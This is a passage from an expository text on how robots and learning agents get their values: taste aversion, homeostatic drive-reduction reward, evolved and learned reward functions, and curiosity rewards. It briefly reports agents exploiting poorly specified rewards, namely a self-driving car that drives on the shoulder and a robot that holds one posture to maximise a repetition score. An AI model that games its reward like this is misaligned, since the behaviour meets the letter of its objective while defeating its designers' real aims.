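When the taste stops, two encounters undo most of what the robot had learned. But if the food loses only its nutrition, each meal still raises the value of the stripe towards 1, because r depends only on taste. The fruit-gathering robot with the worn-out catalyst makes this same mistake, and it too grows with each meal.

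Darwin VII coped with a harder version of the first change. Edelman mentions experiments in which the researchers switched the good and bad tastes after training, and the robot learned the new pairings. The second change could not arise in its enclosure, because steel blocks have no nutritional value to lose and a block was good only because it tasted good. The robot's score of over 90 per cent therefore measures success by its own criterion, and there was no other standard to check that criterion against.

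The agent can notice a change in taste only if it still picks up the blocks. A robot that approaches all striped blocks will soon discover that they have turned bad, but if it backs away from all blob-marked blocks, it won't discover that those have turned good unless it sometimes picks one up by mistake.

Association therefore works well for new means, and for new signs of an outcome that the criterion already judges correctly. It can track a change in an outcome's worth only if some innate signal changes too. It cannot learn from an outcome that no innate signal registers, and in the scrapyard it would make things worse. Because the coolant tastes sweet, the robot would come to value the sight of the old engine and the sound of dripping, and would seek out leaks it had not yet tasted.

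### Letting one innate signal correct another

Defenders of association can answer that the robot's trouble comes from having only one innate signal. Animals have several, and these don't all fail in the same cases. Sweetness usually indicates that a food supplies energy, and illness afterwards marks the exceptions, so the innate response to taste doesn't have to be right about every food.

By the same arithmetic, a single such correction can make the agent avoid a food it used to seek. Suppose that illness counts as −3 and the agent attributes it to the meal. A sweet meal that causes illness is then worth 1 − 3 = −2. If the food's value was 0.875, one such meal lowers it to 0.875 + 0.5(−2 − 0.875), which is about −0.56.

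Many animals learn in much this way, an effect called conditioned taste aversion. Garcia's irradiated rats were an early case. *Another Example of Conditioned Taste Aversion* describes the usual procedure, in which an animal drinks a sweet saccharin solution for the first time and then receives an injection of lithium chloride. The chemical lowers a rat's temperature and slows its heart. Even a single pairing can be enough for the taste of saccharin alone to produce the same reactions.

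Saccharin is a good example because it is sweet but supplies no energy, so an innate liking for sweetness is misplaced from the start. The illness overrides the liking for saccharin without changing the innate response to sweetness in general. *Taste Processing* describes this kind of learning as particularly useful to omnivores, which eat too many different foods for evolution to have produced a separate response to each.

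The correction has to work across the delay between the meal and the illness. In Darwin VII, the value signal rose and fell over nine simulation steps of about 200 milliseconds each, or a little under two seconds. If illness set off such a signal an hour after a meal, it would act mostly on connections that had nothing to do with eating. A temporal-difference learner has a similar difficulty if it discounts by a factor of 0.9 per minute, because an illness an hour away then counts for less than 0.2 per cent of its full weight. Mammals can connect a taste with an illness that begins several hours later, which suggests they have some special means of linking the two.

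Species differ in how long a gap they can bridge. Lyu and Mizunami (2022), in *Conditioned taste aversion in the cricket Gryllus bimaculatus*, gave crickets a sugar solution and injected them with lithium chloride. Crickets that drank 5 to 10 minutes before the injection consumed less sugar solution one or two days later, but those that drank an hour or eight hours before it did not. A cricket could therefore fail to learn to avoid a slow poison that a rat would learn to avoid. A robot's designer would also have to choose how long a gap the robot can bridge, before knowing how slowly the dangers of a new environment act.

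Illness also has to lower the value of whatever caused it. *Impact of the Aversive Effects of Drugs on Their Use and Abuse* describes work on rat poison that began around the Second World War. Rats that survived eating a poisoned bait avoided that bait afterwards, but when Rzóska put the same poison into a different food, they readily ate it. He concluded that the rats had connected the illness with the food and not with the poison, so each new bait could make them ill again. They survived long enough to learn because rats are wary of unfamiliar food and rarely eat a fatal amount at first. A robot with a corrosion sensor would need similar caution.

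Sometimes the food did not cause the illness. *Classical Conditioning* retells a story by the psychologist Martin Seligman, who ate filet mignon with béarnaise sauce and became ill that night. The likely cause turned out to be flu, but he could no longer stand the sauce, even after he learned this. By that account, he avoided the sauce because the flavour itself had become bad, not because he expected it to make him sick again.

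Seligman's mistake shows that illness, like sweetness, is a proxy. It usually follows bad food, but it misleads when something else causes it. When sweetness and illness conflict, the result depends on their relative weights, which evolution or a designer sets. If illness were weighted at −0.5 instead of −3, the sweet but harmful meal would still be worth 0.5, and the agent would keep eating it.

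A wrong aversion can fade if the animal keeps tasting the food without becoming ill, but an animal that avoids the food gets few chances to taste it. Corrections may also fail to change values that the agent learned indirectly, through other learned values. *Do rats learn conditional independence?* reports an experiment by Holland and Rescorla in which reducing the value of a food weakened the response to a cue for the food, but no weakening appeared in the response to a cue for that cue.

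Adding an illness signal to taste would still not correct the robot's mistake about the plum, which is harmless but gives it no energy. The rats turned against saccharin because lithium chloride made them ill, and saccharin's lack of energy played no part. To correct its mistake, the robot would need an innate signal that depends on the energy it has actually gained.

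## Judging outcomes by bodily need

A battery gauge could provide that signal. If reward came from the charge a meal added, a plum that the worn-out fuel cell couldn't use would earn nothing, and the robot would have a reason to look for other food. This is the simplest case of a broader proposal that an outcome is good if it brings the agent's internal state closer to the condition the agent needs to keep working, whatever object or event caused the change.

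In *Design for a Brain*, the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby laid the groundwork for this proposal by looking for a definition of survival that an observer could check. An animal's physiological variables differ widely in how much they matter to its life. Cutting a man's hair from four inches to one changes little, but a fall in his systolic blood pressure from 120 millimetres of mercury to 30 soon kills him. Ashby called variables "essential" if they are closely tied to survival and to one another. If a rat's pulse stops, for example, its breathing soon stops too, and its temperature falls to that of the room. Each essential variable has limits that depend on the species, and an animal survives as long as its behaviour takes none of them outside those limits.

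Ashby proposed finding the essential variables by starting members of a species from many different states and watching what follows. A large change in most variables causes only a passing disturbance, but a large change in an essential variable leads to ever greater deviations. Di Paolo (2006) used Ashby's idea to judge behaviour, counting it as adaptive if it helps keep the essential variables within viable limits. Roboticists usually call these homeostatic variables.

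A criterion based on these variables would reward the robot for any chestnut that charged its battery, even if the designer had never considered chestnuts.

### Reward as the reduction of a need

Ashby's limits only separate life from death, and a learner needs guidance long before it reaches them. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, get this guidance from an older idea of the psychologist Clark Hull. Each variable has a set point, which is its best level. The drive is the distance from the set point, and the reward for an outcome is the amount by which it reduces the drive:

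reward = drive before − drive after

Suppose the set point is 10 and a meal adds 4 units. At level 4, the drive is 6. The meal raises the level to 8, where the drive is 2, so the reward is +4. At level 9, the drive is 1. The same meal raises the level to 13, where the drive is 3, so the reward is −2. A taste sensor would have given a reward of 1 both times.

The designer chooses whether overshooting the set point is penalized. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) distinguishes a drive that counts deviations on both sides of the set point from one that counts only deficits. With the two-sided drive, a robot at level 13 would earn +3 for running its battery down to 10. With the deficit-only drive, it would earn nothing for this, and the meal at level 9 would be worth +1.

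For an agent with several needs, Keramati and Gutkin combine the deviations into one number:

D = (|h₁* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂* − h₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

Here h₁ is the level of the first variable, h₁* is its set point, and so on. When the exponents m and n are both 1, the drive is the sum of the deviations, as in the example. Keramati and Gutkin set n > m > 1, so that large deviations count disproportionately more.

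If n is 4 and m is 2, the drive for a single variable is the square of its deviation. The meal at level 4 now reduces the drive from 36 to 4 and is worth 32. At level 6 it reduces the drive from 16 to 0 and is worth 16, so the hungrier agent values it more. An unrelated need lowers the meal's value. If the agent at level 4 is also 6 units short of water, the meal reduces the drive only from 50.9 to 36.2 and is worth about 15. Keramati and Gutkin cite similar competition between needs in animals, such as hunger suppressing sexual behaviour.

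The same curve makes the agent avoid risk. At level 4, a guaranteed 3 units are worth 27, while an even chance of 6 units or nothing is worth 18 on average.

### What the proof of stability covers

Keramati and Gutkin also prove that an agent that maximises this reward keeps its body as stable as it can. Let D₀ be the drive at the start and D₁, D₂ and so on the drives after each step. The total discounted reward is

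(D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + …

Each drive after the first appears twice, once at the end of a step and once at the start of the next. Collecting the terms gives

D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The agent can't change D₀, and 1 − γ is positive if γ is below 1, so maximizing the total reward also minimizes the discounted sum of the drives.

The proof depends on discounting. Suppose one course of action takes the drive from 6 to 2 and then to 0, and a second takes it from 6 up to 8 and then to 0. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the first gives a total reward of 4 + 0.9 × 2 = 5.8 and the second gives −2 + 0.9 × 8 = 5.2. Without discounting, both give 6, and the agent has no reason to avoid the second course, which is more dangerous. Keramati and Gutkin offer this as an explanation of why animals discount future rewards.

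The proof covers only courses of action that end at the set point, and it takes the variables and their set points as given. It therefore rules out one kind of error, in which an agent earns a lot of reward while neglecting the variables it monitors, but it can't show that these are the right variables to monitor. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that evolution sets the set points and exponents, which would make them part of the animal's innate value.

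An agent can learn to avoid a lethal state without visiting it, provided that it moves in small, reversible steps. In one of Keramati and Gutkin's simulations, an agent started 30 units from its set point with no knowledge of which actions were good. It could move one unit in either direction at each trial, and in a million trials it never strayed more than 40 units from the set point. A long run of steps in the wrong direction is unlikely to happen by chance, and each such step is punished, which makes the next one less likely. An agent that can ruin itself with one drink does not get a series of smaller punishments first.

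### Simulated agents with several needs

In *Hedonic Value*, Cos and colleagues tested a related reward in a simulated agent with three homeostatic variables. Nutrition and stamina fell over time, and the agent could no longer operate if either left its permitted range. Restlessness rose over time but did not affect survival. Eating reduced hunger, resting in a shelter reduced fatigue, and interacting with any object reduced the drive they called curiosity. The agent wandered at random until it met an object, then chose one of the three behaviours.

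The agent learned with an actor-critic method. The critic predicted future reward using the temporal-difference rule, and the actor kept a preference for each behaviour, given the current drives and what the nearby object allowed. If a behaviour turned out better than the critic had predicted, the error raised both the prediction and the actor's preference for that behaviour. The agent followed its strongest preference 80 per cent of the time and chose at random otherwise.

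For a single drive, the reward formula comes down to

reward = 1/(1 + λ) × (drive before − drive after) / drive after

where λ (lambda) is the rate at which the agent meets objects. The first factor makes the same improvement count for more when objects are rare. It is 0.53 in the richest environment and 0.91 in the poorest. The division by the remaining drive makes an improvement count for more when the agent is nearly satisfied. Before the first factor applies, a fall in drive from 0.9 to 0.8 is worth 0.125, while a fall from 0.3 to 0.2 is worth 0.5. Keramati and Gutkin's curved drive has the opposite effect. Both rewards favour recovery, but they disagree about how much a given meal is worth to a starving agent.

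Cos and colleagues ran the agent 20 times in each of three environments. They measured cycle length, which is the number of behaviours the agent needed to get from a random state of need to satisfaction.

| Environment | What objects allowed | Rate λ | Final cycle length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | Every object allowed all three behaviours | 0.9 | 11 |
| Abundant | Half allowed eating, half resting, all interaction | 0.3 | 18 |
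| Scarce | Half allowed only eating, a quarter only resting, a quarter only interaction | 0.1 | 26 |

In the ideal environment, the agent's choices came to match its most urgent drive 72 per cent of the time, up from about 20 per cent at the start. In the abundant environment, they came to match it about 65 per cent of the time. In the scarce one, the agent mostly did whatever the object in front of it allowed, which makes sense if the next chance may be a long way off. Its behaviours there achieved on average 54 per cent of their full possible effect, compared with 88 per cent in the abundant environment. It still satisfied its needs about as well, with an average drive of 0.035 compared with 0.05 in the abundant environment.

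So one criterion led to different and sensible priorities in different environments. Cos and colleagues argue that it also beats a fixed reward, but they didn't run a fixed-reward agent for comparison. Their argument rests on an imagined glutton that keeps eating when full and neglects its other needs. They also set λ by hand for each environment. Food always fed the agent, so the experiment tested how the agent ranked familiar outcomes when opportunities changed, but not how it responded to food that had lost its value.

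Later work has given such agents more complicated bodies and senses. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) surveys deep-learning agents that regulate their internal state while working from camera images and controlling continuous movements. In one simulation, an agent learned to move its whole body only because it had to reach food. Dulberg and colleagues gave each need its own learner, and the learners competed over what to do next. This seemed to work better than a single learner in complex environments. The survey also cites a 2024 experiment as evidence that homeostatic reward can motivate real robots. These results make it more plausible that the method can work for complicated bodies, but researchers still choose which internal variables the agents regulate.

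### Taste as an estimate of what the body will gain

Food takes time to digest, so its effect on the body comes too late to reward the bite that caused it. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that an animal estimates this effect from the food's taste and feel, and immediately calculates the reward from that estimate.

They support this with a 1969 experiment by David McFarland, in which thirsty animals learned to peck a green key for water. The green key then stopped working, and a yellow key delivered water instead. One group received this water by mouth and switched to the yellow key. The other group received it through a tube straight into the stomach and took no interest in the yellow key, although the water would have relieved their thirst just as well. But the animals' satiety depended on the total amount of water they received by either route.

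If the robot estimates from taste, sweetness can still mislead it. Suppose it assumes that anything sweet will add 4 units. Drinking coolant when its gauge reads 4 then earns +4, but the gauge stays at 4. The robot can use the difference between the expected and actual change to correct its estimate. If it halves the error after each drink, the estimate for coolant falls from 4 to 2, then to 1, then to 0.5. The same correction would eventually stop it from eating plums that its worn-out cell can't use.

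Animals seem able to learn in this way. Yoshida and colleagues cite experiments by Grove and colleagues in which mice learned to prefer the fluids that rehydrated them better. But an innate liking can also override the gauge of bodily need. To model overeating, Keramati and Gutkin add a bonus, independent of need, to the reward for very palatable food. With the squared drive, a bonus of 16 on a meal of 4 units has the same effect as raising the set point by 2, so the agent settles above the level its body needs.

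### Salt for rats that had never lacked it

Robinson and Berridge (2013) give striking evidence that bodily need can change an outcome's value in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*. They put 12 rats in a chamber where a metal lever slid out of the wall with a sound, and then a tube delivered a pulse of salt solution, about three times as strong as seawater, into the rat's mouth. A lever on the opposite wall was followed by sugar solution, and a third lever by nothing. After at least 50 pairings, the rats approached and nibbled the sugar lever but turned away from the salt lever, and some pressed themselves against the far wall.

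One night the researchers injected the rats with drugs that produce the bodily signals of sodium shortage, a state these rats had never been in. The next day the salt lever appeared without any salt. The first time it appeared, the rats approached, sniffed and nibbled it, and they pressed it over 1,000 per cent more than on any earlier day. Their interest in the other levers did not increase. When the rats later tasted the salt again, they licked their paws and stuck out their tongues, as rats do with pleasant tastes. After several days with enough sodium, they partly went back to avoiding the lever.

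The temporal-difference rule can't explain the first approach, because the rats' forecast for the lever had been negative and they had no new experience of salt that could raise it. The drive formula can explain it if sodium is one of the variables. Suppose sodium's set point is 10 and a pulse of salt adds 4 units. The pulse is worth −4 to a rat at level 10 and +4 to a rat at level 4.

To benefit from this when it sees the lever, a rat must remember that the lever predicts a salty taste, as well as how unpleasant that taste was. Keramati and Gutkin describe a version of their learner that stores predicted outcomes and calculates their reward from the current internal state. Robinson and Berridge prefer a different formula, but theirs also combines a memory of the taste with the body's current state.

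However, Robinson and Berridge note that in other experiments, rats short of sodium did not choose actions that used to produce salt until they had tasted it again in that state. *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment*, an online essay, compares their result with one such finding, by Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine, which seems to contradict it. Robinson and Berridge think the results differ because of the lever, a distinctive cue that need can make attractive directly. In the other experiments, the rats had to rely on memories of how rewarding an action had been. If they are right, bodily need can change the appeal of a cue in front of the animal more readily than it can change the animal's plans.

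The experiment shows that an innate system can correctly judge an outcome in a state the individual has never experienced, even when that judgment contradicts everything the individual has learned. But the species had experienced that state before. Wild animals often run short of sodium, and elephants in Kenya reportedly follow the smell of volcanic smoke back to a mountain where they have found salt. In rats, a shortage releases hormones that act on particular parts of the brain to produce an appetite for salt. Rats had thus evolved both a way to detect the shortage and a link between a salty taste and what relieves the shortage. The robot at the coolant puddle had no comparable mechanism, because its designer had never dealt with corrosion.

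### Harm without a gauge, and aims without a body

A change that affects no monitored variable produces zero reward, so a robot with only a battery gauge would still accept a liquid that charged its battery while corroding its fuel cell. Defenders of this approach can reply that the robot needs more gauges. *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) proposes that artificial agents monitor energy, strain on their motors, heat, accumulated internal burden and their own uncertainty, and subtract a penalty from their reward when these leave their preferred ranges.

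Uncertainty is the most promising of these for an unfamiliar environment, because it could rise before any part of the body is harmed. It might make the robot hesitate at the puddle, but the robot still wouldn't know whether coolant was harmful. The subtraction also requires someone to decide how much a given strain or risk should count against the robot's success at its task.

Even with the right gauge, a discounting agent gives little weight to slow harm, such as an illness that begins long after a meal. The stability proof allows any γ below 1, so the designer could choose 0.99 instead of 0.9. But if the corrosion raised the drive by 6 units 50 steps after the drink, that harm would count for about 3.6 at γ = 0.99, which is less than an immediate gain of 4.

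Yoshida and colleagues reply that homeostatic agents learn to look ahead. An agent may accept a temporary deviation for the sake of later stability, as the body does when it runs a fever to fight an infection. Agents can also act before a deficit appears, which Hull's original theory could not explain. In an experiment that Keramati and Gutkin model, rats received a cue and then an injection of alcohol every day. The alcohol lowered their body temperature at first, but this effect disappeared over eight days. When the cue came without alcohol on the ninth day, their temperature rose above normal, because they had learned to warm up in advance.

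Those rats had eight chances to learn, and the cold did them no lasting damage. The robot may get fewer chances because of corrosion, and each drink leaves it less able to use what it has learned. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) uses the term "vulnerability" for this vicious circle, in which an agent becomes less able to look after itself as its condition gets worse.

Many aims don't correspond to any bodily variable. Keramati and Gutkin acknowledge that their theory covers only rewards that have a regulatory system, and that extending it to social rewards and novelty is still a challenge. They also accept that survival may be a means to reproduction, and that parents sometimes sacrifice themselves for their young.

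Yoshida and colleagues are more optimistic. They cite a 2025 study by Liu and colleagues of a brain circuit that appears to regulate an animal's social contact, much as other circuits regulate food and water intake. If that is correct, social contact is a bodily need and the theory covers it. They also cite a proposal that people's financial goals act as set points. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* instead links the homeostatic states of two agents, so that one agent's need can become a concern of the other.

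These replies let a drive represent more kinds of aims, but someone or something still has to supply the set point. A person who wants savings of 10,000 dollars has learned that set point, and the drive formula can score progress towards it without showing whether it was a sensible goal. Similarly, a designer could stop the robot from eating the grower's last plum by giving it a variable for the number of plums left on the trees, but the designer would have to think of the grower first.

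## Selecting rewards by their long-run results, and rewarding learning itself

Some of the rats' ancestors happened to have innate values that drew them to salt when they ran short of sodium, and those animals presumably left more offspring. These values could spread without anyone foreseeing the need for sodium. An individual doesn't have to judge every outcome correctly if selection over many lifetimes can find a criterion that works. An engineer could do the same by giving many robots different criteria and keeping the criteria whose robots do best.

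This process has two nested loops. In the inner loop, an agent learns over one life to get as much reward as it can under the criterion it started with. The outer loop compares whole lives on a separate measure called fitness, such as an animal's number of offspring or the baskets of fruit the fruit-gathering robot delivers before it breaks down. The fittest agents pass their criteria to the next generation with small variations. In *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning*, Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek (2020) describe nature this way, with evolution slowly changing the reward function and learning quickly changing behaviour within a life.

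The agent doesn't need to know its own fitness or what lowers it. If robots that value sweetness keep ruining their fuel cells by drinking sweet coolant, they will deliver less fruit, and robots with some other criterion will replace them. This selection doesn't depend on a taste sensor, but it helps only the successors of the robot that drank the coolant.

### When inborn skill hides a bad criterion

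Ackley and Littman (1992), in *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, simulated an ecosystem of creatures that both learned and evolved. Birth and death rates depended on what the creatures did from moment to moment. Each creature inherited two neural networks. One chose its actions and changed with experience. The other stayed the same for life and guided those changes by evaluating the creature's situation. Learning and evolution together did better than either alone.

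Ackley and Littman also traced the history of one successful population that eventually died out. They attribute this partly to an effect they call shielding, in a passage quoted in *Valency for Adaptive Homeostatic Agents* by Damoulas, Cos-Aguilera and colleagues. The creatures were born with the skill of evading carnivores, so they didn't need to be able to learn it. A creature that flees carnivores from birth can survive even if its evaluation network marks carnivores as good. Selection then does little to remove mutations that spoil the evaluation, and the population can end up with values that would teach it the wrong thing.

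Selection therefore corrects a criterion only where the criterion affects behaviour. In the orchard, the weight on damage was undetermined for much the same reason. If the robots inherited their weights, this one could drift from −10 to +10 over the generations without any loss of plums.

### A reward function on the chromosome

Damoulas and colleagues argue that genes shouldn't specify behaviour too closely if the environment keeps changing. In their main simulations, the chromosome carried a reward function, and each agent had to learn its behaviour.

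The agent had one or two drives, each with ten levels from 0.1 to 1.0. The target was 1.0, so a high level meant a satisfied need. At each step, the level changed as follows:

new level = 0.9 × old level + effect of the action

An action could add 0.1, subtract 0.1 or have no effect. At the target level of 1.0, an action that adds 0.1 exactly makes up for the decay, since 0.9 × 1.0 + 0.1 = 1.0. If the agent keeps choosing an action with no effect, the level falls to 0.9 and then to 0.81.

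The researchers compared three models:

| Model | What the chromosome held | Learning within a lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| 1a | A table of rewards for changes in the drives | Q-learning |
| 1b | The weights of a small neural network that computed the reward | Q-learning |
| 2 | The values of the actions themselves | None |

Agents in the first two models practised for at least 10,000 cycles. Every agent then took a test that started with the agent's drives at the lowest level and measured how well the agent reached the target and stayed there. A perfect score was 10 points with one drive and 20 with two. Agents with higher scores were more likely to pass on their chromosomes, which also recombined and mutated.

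With one drive and unchanging effects, all three models produced perfect agents, but the models with learning reached high scores in fewer generations. The difference grew with two drives. On a test that required the best action at every step, evolution without learning had produced no perfect solution after 50,000 generations.

The researchers then inverted the effects of the actions in every generation, so an action that satisfied the parents' needs worsened their children's. After some early fluctuations, the models with learning produced perfect agents generation after generation, while the model without learning kept scoring low and erratically. Even when the inversions came only every 600 generations, that model's average and best scores dropped suddenly at the change.

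Agents that could learn inherited a reward for rising levels. That reward was as useful after an inversion as before it, so each generation could learn for itself which action raised the levels. Agents without learning inherited the choice of action itself, so the action that had been best became the worst after an inversion.

These results support letting selection determine what an agent seeks and letting the agent learn how to get it. They provide less evidence about outcomes whose worth has changed, because the drives and their target stayed the same throughout, so the agents had to find new ways to reach the same target. A test of changed worth could move the target from 1.0 to 0.5. Agents born just after the move would then inherit a reward for overshooting the new target.

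In the simulations, an agent could also choose harmful actions for thousands of cycles without lowering its fitness, because the effects of the actions changed only between lifetimes and fitness depended only on the test after training. The fruit-gathering robot, by contrast, would damage its fuel cell while practising.

### The best reward for a limited learner

One might expect the outer loop to arrive at fitness itself as the reward. If a robot is there to deliver fruit, why not reward it for fruit delivered? Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, show that this can be a poor choice. They define the optimal reward function, r*, as the one whose learners achieve the highest average fitness:

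r* = the r that maximises E[F(h)]

Here h is the history of a whole life in which the agent learns under the reward function r, F(h) is the fitness of that life, and E is the average over the environments the agent might be born into. Finding r* is called the optimal reward problem. Since h also depends on how the agent learns, the best reward for one learner may be bad for another.

In one experiment, an agent lived for 75,000 steps on a six-by-six grid, with food in one corner and water in another. It gained a point of fitness for every step on which it was not hungry. Drinking earned no fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions, and the best gave these rewards:

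| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The agent was hungry most of the time, so the top row mattered most. In that row, thirst lowers the agent's reward by a further 0.04, although thirst isn't part of the fitness score. Every reward function that beat the best purely fitness-based one penalised thirst in this way, but only a narrow range of penalties worked. Some reward functions rewarded not being thirsty so highly that the agent drank too much and ate too little.

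Water was useful in every life, and the best reward function reflected this. The locations of food and water varied from one life to the next, so each agent had to learn them.

In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues report a more extreme case, in which a simulated bird hunted worms in three dead-end corridors. Whenever it ate a worm, a new one appeared at the end of one of the other two corridors. The bird couldn't see a worm until it was standing on it. Its planning model kept no record of where the bird had just looked, so the bird went on expecting worms where it had found them before.

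In a life of 10,000 steps, a bird rewarded only for eating caught 1.1 worms on average, because it usually got stuck. A bird that moved at random caught 60.5. A bird with the best reward the researchers found caught 408.7.

That reward was 0.147 for eating plus 0.989 × (1 − 1/c), where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same situation. The second part is 0 if the bird repeats an action immediately (c = 1) and 0.89 if it waits ten steps. The bird therefore kept patrolling the corridors, which made up for its planner's limited memory. It still needed the small reward for eating, because otherwise it would have eaten worms only as a form of exploration.

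Sorg (2011), in *The Optimal Reward Problem*, argues that designers gain from giving an agent a reward separate from their own goal when the agent is limited in how well it can learn or plan. A chess program rewarded only for winning gets very little feedback, so its designer might also reward it for taking the opponent's queen. If an agent models some situations badly, its designer might punish it for entering them, which Sorg compares to anxiety.

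So a difference between the criterion and the standard, such as the one between sweetness and energy, is not always a defect.

The outer loop still needs a measure of fitness. In nature, anything that reduces an animal's number of offspring counts against its innate values, whether or not anyone has thought of it. In an engineered version, somebody has to write the measure, and it can miss outcomes as easily as the inner loop can. Singh and colleagues counted meals in the worm experiment, so any harm to the bird that didn't reduce its catch would have made no difference to the search. Sorg assumes that designers understand their own preferences, but acknowledges that they often don't. His example is a self-driving car that drives on the shoulder because it is rewarded only for reaching its destination and punished only for crashing.

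### Reward functions that remember

Singh and colleagues searched for good rewards by trying thousands of candidates, which is practical only for simple reward functions. In *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2019) instead use calculus to estimate how a small change to the reward function would alter what the agent learns, and how that would affect its success over its whole life. They then adjust the reward function in the direction that increases this success, and repeat this over many simulated lives.

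Their reward function was a neural network with a memory, which took in the agent's whole history so far, including the task's true rewards. Its output could therefore change over the agent's life, even though the network itself stayed fixed after training.

In one experiment, the agent could visit three objects, A, B and C, whose true rewards stayed constant within a life but differed between lives. The reward for A lay between −1 and 1, for B between −0.5 and 0, and for C between 0 and 0.5. The learned reward function encouraged the agent to try A and C and then return to whichever was better, but discouraged it from ever visiting B. In another experiment, the agent needed a key to open any box, but earned nothing for the key itself. Agents trained on the true rewards never learned to open a box, while agents trained on the learned reward function came close to the best possible strategy.

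Zheng and colleagues also directly tested how agents respond when the worth of objects changes. One of objects A and C was worth 1 and the other −1, and the two values swapped every 250 attempts at the task. A few attempts before a swap, the learned reward function began to penalise the agent for sticking with the better object. This made the agent's behaviour less fixed, and it adapted faster after the swap than agents with other rewards.

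A criterion fixed at birth can therefore prepare an agent for changes in what familiar things are worth. But this one had the advantage of receiving the true rewards as input, whereas the fruit-gathering robot has only a taste sensor. The network could also learn when to expect the swaps, because they followed the same timetable in every life, whereas the robot's fuel cell wears out unpredictably.

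The learned rewards also worked for agents that differed from those in training. They remained useful when the researchers swapped left with right and up with down, added diagonal moves, or switched to another learning algorithm. Two methods that passed on behaviour instead of reward did poorly with reversed moves. But when nothing changed, one of these methods did better than the learned reward, because its agents already knew how to move around at birth. Zheng and colleagues say that a learned reward carries over to new actions as long as the goal stays the same. The goal also stayed the same in Damoulas and colleagues' simulations, which helped the agents there.

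### Rewarding learning itself

Zheng and colleagues' simplest environment was a set of empty rooms with a hidden goal. The learned reward function encouraged the agent to visit new places until it found the goal, and then to keep returning to it. Something like curiosity emerged because it was useful, without anyone writing it into the reward.

Roboticists also write rewards for learning itself by hand. These rewards, called intrinsic motivation, depend on properties of learning such as novelty or progress, whatever the outcome. They belong at the general end of the trade-off between specific and general value systems, because an agent can find something to learn almost anywhere.

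Singh and colleagues cite evidence that animals are curious by nature and don't just associate exploring with food or safety. Hungry rats will sometimes explore unfamiliar places instead of eating, and rats will cross electrified grids to reach new places. Monkeys press a bar for a chance to look out of a window. Children explore very soon after birth, before they have had much chance to learn its benefits. Exploration also keeps its appeal without further pairings with food, whereas value learned from such pairings fades once they stop.

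Another of their simulations suggests why selection might favour curiosity. An agent lived for 20,000 steps among boxes that contained no food until halfway through its life. Under the best reward function, a hungry agent received a reward of −0.05 per step in most situations, but −0.01 when a box was half open. The agent therefore learned to open boxes while they were empty, and was ready to eat as soon as food appeared. An agent with a purely fitness-based reward could learn that opening boxes led to food only after the food appeared. Some reward functions made agents open the boxes even more often, but those agents didn't take the time to eat.

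### Novelty and progress

Huang and Weng measured novelty by the difference between what their robot predicted it would see and what it saw. The robot's total reward was a weighted sum of punishment, positive reward and novelty, with punishment weighted most and novelty least.

When the simulated robot faced an unchanging scene without a trainer, it first stared straight ahead, but that view soon became predictable. After about 300 steps, it could predict what it would see after every action, so no action earned a novelty reward and it chose actions at random. The researchers then added a toy that moved unpredictably. The robot kept staring at the toy because its predictions never became accurate.

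A robot that seeks out whatever it predicts worst can get stuck like this. Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007), in *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*, describe a robot that might keep running into a wall at speed because it can't predict how it will bounce. They propose rewarding learning progress instead, which is the amount by which predictions have recently improved:

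reward = earlier average error − recent average error

Suppose a robot is learning to grip a cup and its average error falls from 0.8 to 0.5. It earns a reward of 0.3, the drop in its error. If it watches random noise, its error might stay at 0.9, which earns nothing. Practicing a skill it has already mastered also earns nothing, because the error is low and can hardly fall further.

But this formula can mislead when the robot changes activity. If its error is 0.6 at gripping and 0.2 at following a moving object, switching from one to the other looks like progress of 0.4, although the robot has learned nothing. Oudeyer and colleagues therefore calculate progress by comparing errors in similar situations. They tested their system on a physical robot, placed on a baby's play mat with objects it could learn to manipulate. The robot first spent its time in situations that were easy to learn,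 gradually moved on to harder ones, and avoided those in which it could learn nothing.

Rewarding a robot for learning itself also makes sense, because play can give it skills that may help with challenges no one can yet foresee.

### Four value systems on one robot

Merrick (2010), in *A Comparative Study of Value Systems for Self-Motivated Exploration and Learning*, compared four value systems on a crab-like Lego robot. The robot had one motor for the legs on each side and could sense its motor positions, tilt and acceleration. The first value system rewarded novelty, and the second rewarded interest, which Merrick defines as moderate novelty. The third rewarded competence by giving the robot reward for repeating an experience as long as it was still learning from it. The fourth gave random rewards as a baseline.

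Each value system ran five times for 4,000 steps, or about half an hour. Merrick measured how much of that time the robot spent repeating sequences of postures, which she took as a sign that it was using something it had learned. The three motivated systems led to significantly more repetition than random reward, but did not differ significantly from one another. Even with these systems, the robot spent more than half its time exploring.

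The reward affected how the robots spread out their repetitions. With novelty or interest as the reward, they returned to the same sequence for short periods, up to three times in a run. With competence as the reward, they practised a sequence for longer but usually only once. Most of the sequences were short and simple, such as raising and lowering the legs. Some were as long as 106 postures but had no obvious use.

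None of the value systems taught the robot to walk. An earlier robot with a single motor for all its legs had learned to walk under a variant of the competence reward, but Merrick concludes that such simple rewards reach their limits even on this fairly simple machine. Although the robot's sensors were noisy, seeking novelty worked at least as well as seeking interest, so noise was less of a problem than critics of novelty rewards had expected. Merrick suggests that random readings don't recur often enough for the robot to learn to seek them.

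Merrick also tried a form of interest that did not punish the robot for very familiar experiences. The robot held its starting posture throughout its life, which earned it a very high score for repetition. She therefore warns against judging a robot by that score alone.

### Learning without judging the result

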